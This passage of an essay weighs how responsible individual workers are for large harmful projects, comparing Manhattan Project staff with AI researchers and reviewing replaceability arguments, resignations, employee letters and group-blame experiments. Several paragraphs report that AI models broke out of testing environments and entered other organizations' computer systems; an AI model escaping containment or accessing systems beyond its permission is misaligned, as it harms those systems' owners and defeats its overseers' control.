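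Weapons laboratories had a similar problem after nuclear testing stopped. Gusterson (2005) describes the remaining designers trying to train new scientists to maintain weapons they could not test. Even a change of epoxy could frighten a design team, because nobody was sure the weapon would still work.

### Whether being replaceable is an excuse

In "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover asked what follows if a researcher really is replaceable. One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone else will do it if he does not. If he is right, and only the consequences matter, it is hard to explain why he should refuse.

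Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry as they did the first week, but each bandit might say that he has harmed nobody, because no villager would notice the loss of one bean. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm, even if nobody could notice that fraction.

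The bean example does not settle the scientist's case, because a bandit who stays at home saves the villagers a hundred beans, whereas if the scientist stays at home, someone else invents the weapon. Glover mainly answered this kind of excuse by looking for effects it leaves out, such as the example a refusal sets for others. He was less impressed by the idea that people should keep out of wrongdoing even when doing so changes nothing, because that can put a clean conscience ahead of what happens to everyone else.

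Whether a refusal changes anything depends partly on how many other people would refuse. Suppose that ten people are qualified for a job, and that each of the other nine would accept it with a probability of 0.5, independently of the rest. If you refuse, the chance that the job stays empty is

0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002

or one in 500. If each of the others would accept with a probability of only 0.1, it is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

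The job market is the same size in both cases, but the excuse that someone else would have done the work is nearly always true in the first case and true only about three times in five in the second. If people accept harmful jobs because they expect somebody else to take them, they help make the excuse true.

The excuse may also help someone decide whether to take a job, but it does not settle who is responsible for the work, because it does not change who did it. If the scientist's weapon kills people, he is still the person who developed it, not the applicant who came second. Thompson's reply that every possible replacement could make the same excuse applies here too, though it has to be adapted when the replacement is an AI system, which cannot make excuses. Somebody would still have to decide to run the system, and that person could not defend the decision by saying that the researcher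 would have done the work by hand.

In a guide last substantially updated in August 2024, 80,000 Hours says that "someone else would do it anyway" is a fairly weak excuse, even as a guide to choosing a job. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and doing harmful work better does more harm. The organization sees high salaries and fast hiring as signs that AI companies are short of talent, so that one more good researcher means more research. It adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much, and that common morality gives people a strong reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if it would get done anyway.

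The excuse that someone else would have done the work is much weaker for a research lead who has spent five years learning how her company trains its models than for a new graduate applying for a junior post, because no outside applicant has the lead's experience. For the graduate, hiring is partly luck. If a thousand people apply, the best and second-best candidates may be almost equally good, and a company that is short of exceptional researchers may have plenty of competent ones to choose from. Replaceability is difficult to model, but that doesn't make it unimportant.

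### Carlsmith on the employee and the employer

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about risks from AI, gave a different reason for taking such a job. In November 2025 he explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, to help design the character of Anthropic's model. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he did not base his decision on that. In his view, someone may be right to work for an organization that does harm overall if their own work there does good.

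Carlsmith accepts that a new employee will, by default, strengthen whatever the organization is already doing. He thinks the employee's particular work can outweigh this, as it might for someone who studies how to make AI safe. Even if such a job has good consequences, he sees its moral permissibility as a further question, though he believes it is permissible for some people he knows. He also puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future at 10% or more.

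The argument works only if the employee is hard to replace in the part of the job that does good. If someone equally careful would otherwise have designed the model's character, Carlsmith adds little by joining. An employee therefore cannot take credit for the good she does and dismiss the harm as something that would have happened anyway, unless the harmful work is easier for the company to staff.

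Someone else might sometimes have done the work. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fill jobs that make models more capable, while 80,000 Hours reports that some roles aimed at reducing risk are very hard to fill. But the two kinds of work can be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered a safety technique. It also made models more useful, and so arguably sped up the whole field. Someone who worked on it would have to count any such speedup, as well as the safety benefits, among the results of her work.

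If her effect is good overall, that would justify taking the job, but it would not show that she has no responsibility for what the company does. On Kutz's principle, she would still be accountable for a wrong she intentionally took part in. Carlsmith's argument is better understood as a defense of her choice. She would be like Kaiserman's bystander, who may deserve praise for diverting the trolley but is still responsible for the death that follows.

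Companies use the replaceability excuse too. Carlsmith thinks that the benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, do not currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it anyway. He also warns that people can misuse this reasoning when they simply want to be involved. He believes some competitors would continue even if Anthropic stopped. He would prefer enforceable limits on everyone, which would make the excuse false because nobody else could do the work.

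### What high pay proves

A researcher who accepts $5 million a year seems inconsistent if she says that anyone could have done her job and means that her employer would not have missed her. The employer presumably would not pay so much for someone it could replace at once. But a high salary can have causes other than a lasting shortage of people who can do the work.

One reason for high pay is speed. If a company values a month's lead over its rivals at $100 million, it could afford to pay $5 million to someone who brought its next model forward by a day and a half. It would pay her that much even though the same model would have appeared without her a day and a half later.

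Rivalry can raise pay further. Suppose that each of two companies would gain $10 million by employing her and lose $10 million if she worked for the other. Each would then be willing to pay up to $20 million, even if her choice between them didn't affect when the technology arrived. 80,000 Hours also describes pay packages that reward employees for staying longer, which some employees experience as "golden handcuffs".

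A highly paid researcher can say without contradiction that her company needed her and that the world would soon have had a similar model anyway. How much this reduces her responsibility depends on the outcome. She may well have been replaceable if the outcome is the existence of powerful AI by 2030. But if it is the release of one model in March, before anyone had finished testing it, a delay of a few weeks could have mattered a great deal, and her salary is evidence that she could have caused one.

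Low pay is also poor evidence that the machinist was easy to replace. The American government controlled wages during the war, so employers could not freely raise pay to attract workers in scarce trades. Some machinists at Los Alamos were soldiers on Army pay.

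## What the contributor knew and had the power to change

On Thompson's account, a researcher's responsibility depends more on what she knew about the dangers of her work, and whether she could have done anything about them, than on the size of her team, because he excuses innocent ignorance and asks what else a person could realistically have done. We can't infer her knowledge or her power to act from her salary.

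### What the Manhattan Project told its workers

Most operators at Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant were young women, many of them just out of high school. They sat at panels and turned knobs to keep needles within a set range. Their supervisors taught them what to do when a needle drifted but did not tell them that the machines were separating uranium for a bomb. Most found out only when they heard about Hiroshima. They could do the job well without knowing its purpose. Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who headed the Manhattan District, recalled a contest in which the operators produced more than a team of scientists, who kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations.

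An operator in this position had a very strong excuse. Her employer had hidden the plant's purpose from her, and she could lose her job for asking too many questions.

Scientists at Los Alamos learned much more. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber opened a lecture course for new arrivals by explaining that the aim was to build a bomb. Oppenheimer also persuaded Groves to let the scientific staff discuss one another's work at a regular colloquium. Machinists did not usually attend, so a machinist might know that he was making parts for a weapon but not what kind.

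Some soldiers in the Special Engineer Detachment knew even less at first. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that those who ran the laboratory's calculating machines did not know what the numbers were for until Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them. They then began working at night and, by Feynman's account, finished nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months. Once they knew the purpose, they could no longer plead ignorance, and they were also contributing about nine times as fast.

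The physicists knew that if the bomb worked, the military could use it to destroy a city, though they did not know exactly how powerful it would be. Their bets before the first test ranged from zero to the equivalent of 45,000 tons of TNT.

### What AI researchers can know

An AI researcher is more like the physicist than the operator, since she knows what she is building. Some of the starkest warnings about it come from her own colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Carlsmith gave a similar figure when he joined the company.

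Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. This may be because they see more of the evidence. But people already worried about AI may also have been more likely to join Anthropic early and rise there.

A researcher who had never met these people could have learned about the risk from published surveys. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers, and Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

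Researchers can also learn about test results and accidents before the public does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and got into real computer systems, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The employees who investigated these incidents had information the public could not have had. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays a later Axios report in which more than two dozen people described a split between researchers and executives over whether to keep developing the most advanced models.

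But not everyone who works on a model knows the same things. A company that fears leaks has a reason to show its most sensitive results to only a few senior people. A data labeler at an outside firm may not know which model her ratings will train, which makes her position more like the Oak Ridge operator's than the research lead's.

Employees may also not know what their company does outside the laboratory. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticizes Anthropic for privately circulating a draft federal bill that would have made it very hard for the government to halt dangerous AI development. He complains that the secrecy made it difficult for its staff to object. Even employees who were hard to replace could not oppose a proposal they had never heard of.

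### What AI researchers should foresee

The harms of AI are much less certain than those of a working atomic bomb. Nobody can check a 10% estimate of the risk against a record of past cases, and well-informed people disagree enormously about how large it is. So a researcher might say that she knew what she was building but not what it would do.

The strength of this excuse depends on whether she knew about the risk. A reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk, like a driver who speeds past a school for fun. A negligent person is unaware of a risk they should have known about, like a driver who never looks at the signs. Unlike the Oak Ridge operator, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't plead ignorance if it happens. She has to argue that the risk was justified, perhaps because the benefits were large enough or because a less careful company would otherwise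 have taken it.

Even a small probability may need justifying if the harm is large enough. One chance in a thousand of killing eight billion people amounts on average to eight million deaths, far more than the two atomic bombs caused. That risk comes from everybody's work together, and a researcher has to justify only what her own work adds. But if she raised the chance of extinction by one in a billion, that would still amount to eight deaths on average. No one can measure so small an effect, and she may sincerely believe that her work lowers the risk.

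Negligence is harder to judge, especially when a system works as its designers intended. Suppose an engineer builds a program that recommends videos people will keep watching. It does this very well and has no bugs, but it also shows some viewers more and more extreme material. Although she never meant to affect anyone's politics, we might still expect her to have thought of this risk.

Outsiders will find it hard to check her claim that nobody could have foreseen the result, because only other experts know enough to judge it. The company may also have paid no one to look for harms to other people, in which case anyone who had looked might have foreseen this one. It might also have taken several people to see it, if one knew how the program chose videos and another knew how viewers were reacting. Each would then have had a reason to share what they knew.

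Some professionals don't know about the standards that already exist. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them with technical backgrounds. They found 20 interview passages about practitioners who were unaware of, or had no contact with, the standards meant to guide them, but no such passages in the 15 academic papers they reviewed. The interviewees were not necessarily frontier researchers, so the study can't show how common this is at the leading companies. But ignorance of published professional guidelines is a weak excuse, because it is easy to fix.

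### Advice, decisions and budgets

Someone who foresees a danger may have no power to prevent it. People can have several kinds of power over a project, and those who do the work often lack the others:

| Kind of power | Manhattan Project | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Operators, machinists and physicists | Researchers and engineers |
| Advising | A panel of four physicists, including Oppenheimer, which advised on the bomb's use | Safety teams, internal advisory groups and outside evaluators |
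| Deciding on use or release | President Truman and senior officials | The chief executive or other senior executives, subject to the board |
| Controlling money and equipment | Groves and the War Department, with funds from Congress | Executives and the board, who depend on investors and suppliers of computing power |

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, divided authority over model releases. A Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, the chief executive or someone he appointed made the decision, and the board could reverse it. A researcher could do essential work on a model without having a vote at any stage.

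Control of computing power can matter as much as the right to decide on a release. In 2023 OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. When Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Its members could choose which safety experiments to propose but needed computing power to run them.

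The Manhattan Project's physicists could know a great deal about the bomb and still have little say in its use. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned Truman not to use it unless Japan had first refused publicly announced terms of surrender, but he apparently never saw the petition.

A contributor who can't change the project may at least be able to leave. A soldier in the Special Engineer Detachment couldn't resign, and a civilian machinist who quit could lose his protection from the draft. An AI researcher can usually resign without facing anything comparable.

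Someone can also be formally responsible for a decision or system but have no authority to intervene, which Nguyen and colleagues call "nominal responsibility". For example, a company might name an employee as responsible for a model's safety but allow her only to write a report, while executives decide whether to release the model. If they ignore an accurate report, it would be unfair to blame her for the release merely because of her title. She would still be responsible for any mistakes in the report.

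The evidence for nominal responsibility is thin. The researchers found three relevant passages in the academic papers and three in the interviews, and they caution that their counts don't measure how common a problem is. Still, the idea is useful because it leads us to ask what a person with an impressive title could have stopped.

### Bahat's case for staff power

Bahat, the investor who described how few people can build frontier models, thinks these people have far more power than their job titles suggest. In his Brookings essay, he argues that AI companies have more to fear from losing staff than other technology companies do. Staff also know which safety fixes might help and which could backfire, and they can act much faster than a government can pass a law. Even fairly new employees can influence which features a company builds and how it tests a model.

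Bahat concedes that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone. Training one model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and the company's leaders control that money. Some people have resigned after finding they couldn't change their company's direction, and he expects others to take their places, often with similar ideas. He would like staff to organize, and suggests they press for a board representative or a works council, a body through which employees advise management.

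There is some evidence that staff have influenced company policy. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California.

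But OpenAI told Curi that its policies were a response to what it was seeing in its technology and how fast that technology was advancing. People close to the AI companies also told her that executives had adapted to a political backlash and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. Employees have reason to exaggerate their influence, and a company to deny that it gave in to them. Staff pressure may well have contributed, but it was not the only cause.

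### Whether the company changes the employee

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks AI companies influence the people who join them, rather than the other way around. In 2016 she favored putting people who cared about safety into OpenAI. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she tells such people to quit, because one person can't change a company of a thousand that has investors to satisfy and rivals to beat. She also thinks working for AI companies, or hoping to, keeps people from speaking publicly about the dangers.

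Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that this advice was overstated. He had not seen the inevitable corruption she described, and he thought experience at a frontier company could give people more expertise and a better platform. Another commenter suspected that almost everyone believes they influence others more than others influence them. They can't all be right, because any influence one person has is influence someone else receives. But a few senior people could still influence their colleagues much more than their colleagues influence them.

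Elmore thinks it made some sense to try to shape the AI companies' culture when they were small. If she is right, members of a small company may be more responsible because they have more power to change it. This reasoning doesn't depend on dividing responsibility into shares. But the size that matters might be that of a member's own team of a dozen people, if those are the people the member can persuade.

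The commenter also suggested that people who take these jobs anyway live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company, and announce in advance what would make them leave. These precautions will make it easier for an employee to resign and make her threat to resign more believable.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with a team of scientists from Britain. He had worked on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned the attempt, and he asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues his real reasons for leaving. He left on Christmas Eve. Much of what we know about his motives comes from an essay he published in 1985.

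Rotblat asked only for permission to leave, and he got it. The laboratory tested its first bomb less than seven months later, and there is no sign that his absence delayed it. He couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he had little chance of persuading any of them to follow. His departure was therefore a poor test of what a larger or more public walkout might have achieved.

Leaving limited his responsibility, since he added nothing to the project once his reason for helping was gone. Most of his influence came later. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and in 1995 he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the organization.

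### The threat to leave OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

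The threat was probably a major cause of Altman's return, since OpenAI could barely have operated if the employees had left. But Microsoft had offered to hire them, which made leaving much easier, and investors were also pressing for his return. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the letter.

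The board had the formal power to choose the chief executive, but the staff made that power very hard to use. However, they were helping a leader who wanted to come back. Staff might find it much harder to make a chief executive cancel a profitable model, because he would oppose them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees at several AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", which called for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports more than 1,300 signatories, while Curi reports more than 1,000.

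OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' recent break-ins to other organizations' computers. Nolan describes these steps as partly a response to the employees' concerns, but the break-ins gave the companies an obvious reason to act even without the letter. The pauses also fell short of what the signatories wanted. On August 28 OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time.

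In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down, Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and OpenAI scrapped the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, recounts these events in order without claiming that one caused another. The letter may have made it easier for the executives to support a slowdown, but so may the incidents and the public alarm.

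### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He resigned publicly, almost certainly on Tuesday, September 8, 2026. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) gives that date, ABC7 Los Angeles and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* both give Tuesday, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives late Tuesday. Nolan dates the resignation to Monday, which would be September 7.

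Before leaving the company, Coxon told his bosses about his concerns and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even this would make him "complicit in the race", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. When he left, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and asked other employees to rethink their work. According to The Next Web, he considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it. He did not claim that it was fake.

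He also gave up money to leave. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he resigned two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and that his announcement got more than 115 million views. Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly supported some of his claims. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked him to testify at a hearing on AI.

Coxon clearly caused the attention, and probably would not have received the invitation without it. It is much less clear that he changed what the companies did. Amodei called for a slower pace only a few days later, but the employees' letter and the break-ins had come first. In November Anthropic still went public, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By then Coxon thought only political action could slow the companies down.

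Coxon had inside knowledge, was willing to give up money and, unlike Rotblat, was free to explain himself to the public. His influence seems to have come from these rather than from being hard to replace, since a former colleague quoted by Mint called him a "normal researcher". An equally skilled researcher who left without giving a reason would probably have had little effect.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

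In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Kanchwala reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by sharing material with an outside AI safety organization. The three then wrote to the company's board and several of its advisory bodies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* describes the letter, in which they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company, and to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. They also feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to speak freely.

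OpenAI denied that it had fired the three safety researchers for raising concerns. In the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors. But it had already promised to bring in assessors, so we can't credit the letter with that decision.

The reasons for the dismissals remain in dispute, but the company was willing to lose three specialists at once, which suggests that scarcity alone does not protect staff. Safety researchers may also have less leverage than equally skilled people who build the next model, because the company may not miss their work as quickly.

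### Acting alone and acting together

The most successful of these efforts involved hundreds of people, so it doesn't follow that any one of them had much power. Suppose OpenAI's board would have given in once 500 employees threatened to leave. With 700 signatures, nobody was pivotal, because 699 would have worked just as well. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, each person who signed had a degree of responsibility of

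1 / (700 − 500 + 1) = 1/201

The people who start a letter or give it credibility may matter more than those who sign later. If one respected researcher persuades 50 colleagues to sign, her decision could affect the result even though her own signature doesn't. Hubinger and Marks may have helped Coxon in a similar way, since readers could no longer dismiss him as one disgruntled former employee.

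A much smaller group might be enough if its members are hard to replace. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argued that a company would want to negotiate if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out. This is an opinion, and the dismissals at OpenAI are some reason to doubt it. But losing a dozen people building the next model would probably hurt a company more than losing three safety researchers.

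Organized employees could also answer the excuse that a rival will do the work anyway. Suppose OpenAI's managers expect Anthropic to build a system that is harder to monitor, so they want to build one too. OpenAI's employees could ask Anthropic's employees whether they would strike if Anthropic tried it. If both groups agreed to refuse, neither company would have to fear that the other was about to build one. According to the essay, however, this would do little to stop Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek, and some agreements of this kind might be legally doubtful.

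When employees can act together like this, "I couldn't have stopped it alone" is a weaker excuse. A researcher who refuses to sign a letter because one name makes no difference may be right about her own name, but if hundreds of colleagues reasoned the same way, the letter would fail. Whether she should sign still depends on whether the demand is good and what she would lose by signing.

This leverage may not last. Astral Codex Ten warned that AI systems that can improve themselves could start making the researchers obsolete as early as 2027. A researcher who expects that has a reason to raise her objections now rather than wait until she is more senior.

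## How group size alters the responsibility people feel and assign

The responsibility a researcher feels, or that others assign to her, can differ from the responsibility she actually has, even when everyone knows exactly what she did, knew and could have changed. The presence of other people seems to affect both felt and assigned responsibility. The experiments on this mostly used students or online volunteers, in groups of two to eight.

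### Witnesses to an emergency

In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published an experiment on why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about their problems at college. One of the voices, which was a recording, then began to choke and stammer as if the speaker were having a seizure. Some students believed nobody else could hear it. Others believed one or four other students could also hear it, but they couldn't tell how those students were reacting.

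In Darley and Latané's experiment, 85% of students who thought they were the only witness to a seizure went for help before it ended. The figure fell to 62% with one other supposed witness and 31% with four. These three conditions were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students. Darley and Latané attributed the drop to "diffusion of responsibility", in which each witness feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms were visibly upset, so indifference does not explain their failure to help.

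Yet the victim might have been no worse off with more witnesses. If five real students had each gone for help with a probability of 0.31, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them went would have been

1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84

which is almost the same as with a single witness.

Campos-Mercade (2022), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, used a laboratory experiment and data from field experiments on bystanders to study when a group does worse than one person. He found that if most people are moral, a good outcome is more likely when one person is alone, but if most are immoral, it is more likely in a group. As an invented example, suppose 90% of people would help a victim when alone but only 30% would in a group of five. The victim's chance of getting help then falls from 90% to 83%. If instead 10% would help when alone and 5% in a group of five, the chance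 rises from 10% to 23%.

A larger group doesn't excuse a witness who does nothing, even when it helps the victim. If nobody helps, each witness is in the same position as the safety reviewers who all stayed silent when any one of them could have stopped a release. If one of 300 employees assumes that a colleague has already reported a dangerous test result, she may feel 1/300 responsible for the silence, although her report alone would have ended it.

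### Ten euros for a mouse

Someone who refuses to work on a harmful project often can't know whether refusing will prevent any harm, whereas a witness who goes for help knows that the victim will get it. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people behave under that uncertainty.

In one experiment, 252 people, mainly students, chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Of these, 124 each decided alone about one mouse, and 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Every group member who chose the money received €10, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. The members decided at the same time, without knowing what the others would do.

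Of those deciding alone, 46.0% chose to kill the mouse, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every group lost all its mice. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 25 if deciding in a group had no effect, so the result is not overwhelming evidence by itself. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, but the subjects learned this only afterwards.

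Falk and colleagues also asked group members how likely they thought all seven others were to have chosen to save the mice, the only case in which their own choice would matter. People who thought this less likely were more willing to kill. From these answers, the researchers estimated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice if they had decided alone. That estimate relies on a statistical model, since nobody faced this choice.

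The researchers then repeated the experiment with money for a children's cancer charity. Each person could keep €10 or give it up for a €15 donation. In the groups of eight, if anyone kept the money, the whole €120 donation was lost. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups, a clearer difference than with the mice. When the same people unexpectedly had to choose again, the share keeping the money hardly changed among those deciding alone but rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups. By then, the group members had learned that their donation was gone.

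In a third version, group members chose one after another and knew what the earlier members had done. In the first round, about 32% took the money if the donation was still intact, compared with about 95% if someone had already destroyed it. Employees who believe a rival company has already started a dangerous project may reason the same way. But once the donation was destroyed, further selfish choices did no extra harm, whereas a second company building a dangerous system could add to the danger.

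These results suggest that people behave worse in a group because they doubt that their own choice matters, and not simply because the group is large. The doubt was usually justified. Given how many people chose the money in the first round of the charity experiment, the chance that seven others would all give it up was about 0.2%, and most group members overestimated their influence. But the members who took the money could all offer the same excuse, and together they destroyed every donation. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses. He said the company would have found somebody else if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him.

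Doubt about making a difference can't be the whole explanation. In *Moral transgressions by groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2021) had groups of three vote on whether to do something immoral. More people voted for it when the rules required more votes, even when the researchers counted only the votes that decided the result. The researchers call this guilt sharing. If it also happens in companies, requiring several executives to approve a risky release could make each of them more comfortable approving it, even though each could stop it.

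### Do people divide blame into shares?

People who judge others also seem to go easier on members of a group, at least for some harms. *Perceptions of blame and due punishment in group transgressions*, a summary from LMU Munich, describes an experiment in which people assigned less punishment to each member of a group that had caused a death than to someone who had caused one alone, whether the death was intentional or accidental. But when a murder attempt failed, they punished lone and group offenders equally. The researchers suspect that people divide causal responsibility for the damage among the offenders, which they can't do if there is no damage.

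If so, these judges committed the pie fallacy and would be too lenient toward every member of a large project, including its leaders.

But people don't always divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun examined this in *Responsibility is divisible by two, but not by three or four* (2011). According to the summary of the research in *Responsibility judgments of wins and losses in the 2013 chess championship*, people's ratings of two partners tend to add up to 100%. With three or more people, judges stop dividing a fixed total unless the experimenter tells them to hand out a limited number of points. An experiment's instructions can therefore make it look as if people naturally divide responsibility into shares of a fixed total.

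Responsibility need not have a fixed total, so ratings that add up to more than 100% are not necessarily a mistake. They would be a mistake if people were dividing a fixed total, such as the hours worked on a project.

People do overestimate their own share of a group's work. The psychologists Juliana Schroeder, Eugene Caruso and Nicholas Epley asked 699 business students what percentage of their study group's work they had personally done. PsyPost reports that the percentages consistently added up to more than 100%, and according to Cosmos' *Work in a big team?*, the total exceeded 140% in the biggest groups. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of keeping track of everyone's work in a large team rather than to vanity.

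Overclaiming is compatible with diffusion of responsibility. In a group of eight whose claims add up to 140%, the average member claims 17.5% of the work. That is more than an equal share of 12.5%, but much less than a member of a pair would probably claim. An AI researcher could likewise exaggerate how much of a model she built and still feel only slightly responsible for what it does.

### Being pivotal and being needed

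*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) offers an alternative to the idea that people simply divide blame by the number of people involved. It argues that they judge a team member's responsibility by two things. One is whether that person's success or failure decided the result, or how close it came to doing so, which Chockler and Halpern's measure calculates. The other is how critical the person was to the task before anyone acted.

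In one experiment, 40 online participants judged the players in an imaginary game show. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams needed every player to succeed, while others needed only one success from a pair or a larger group. The participants rated, from 0 to 100, how responsible a particular player was for the team's result.

Responsibility ratings for a loss depended on how many teammates' results would also have had to change for the team to win, and on whether the team needed the player to succeed. Among players whose success the team needed, the average rating was 48 if two teammates' results would also have had to change, and 58 if one would. It rose to between 82 and 90 if the player's failure alone had cost the team the game. When one teammate's result would also have had to change, the average was 66 for a player whose success the team needed,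 and 25 for one of three players who could have done the same job.

Participants sometimes gave more weight to a player's role in the team than to whether that player alone could have changed the result. Suppose all four members of a team fail. If one success would have been enough, any of them could have won the game, so Chockler and Halpern give each a degree of responsibility of 1. If the team needed all four successes, each gets only 1/4. Yet participants held a player more responsible when all four successes were needed.

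By the same reasoning, people might blame five silent safety reviewers too little if any one of them could have stopped a release. But blaming someone more because she was needed isn't always a bias. Someone who knows that nobody else can do a job has less reason to assume it will get done without her. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that this is why we blame a lone bystander more than each member of a crowd.

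This account also fits the common reaction to the machinist and the researcher. People may see the machinist as one of many men who could do his job, and the researcher as someone the project couldn't do without. They would then blame her more even if both projects employed the same number of people. They could be wrong about the machinist, since some machinists were hard to replace. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge a real workforce, since its largest teams had four players and no managers.

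### When the teammate is an AI system

Who the other members are can matter as well as how many there are. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI system. In the scenario, an investigation found that the pair had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but nothing suggested that one was more to blame than the other.

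People assigned the employee 7 to about 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was an AI system rather than a human. In the first study, 302 people imagined being the employee and rated their own responsibility at an average of 48 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. The fourth study, with 601 people, found a similar difference whether participants imagined themselves or somebody else in the job.

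The second study, with 602 people, suggested that a little under half of the difference in responsibility arose because participants thought the employee had more freedom to act independently than the AI system did. In the fourth study, participants' views of how much of a mind the teammate had did not explain the difference.

The effect could matter at a company where AI systems already do part of the research. If a researcher and an AI system together cause an accident, colleagues may put most of the blame on her without checking how much control she had. She may also blame herself too much.

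But the studies don't measure how large this error would be at an AI company. All four used imaginary mistakes at a bank, and the researchers did not register their analysis plans in advance. In the last three, participants moved a slider between the two teammates, so giving one more responsibility meant giving the other less. The teams also had only two members, and people tend to divide responsibility between two people even without a slider.

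### Blaming an industry is not blaming its employees

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven kinds of actors were for addressing 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3.

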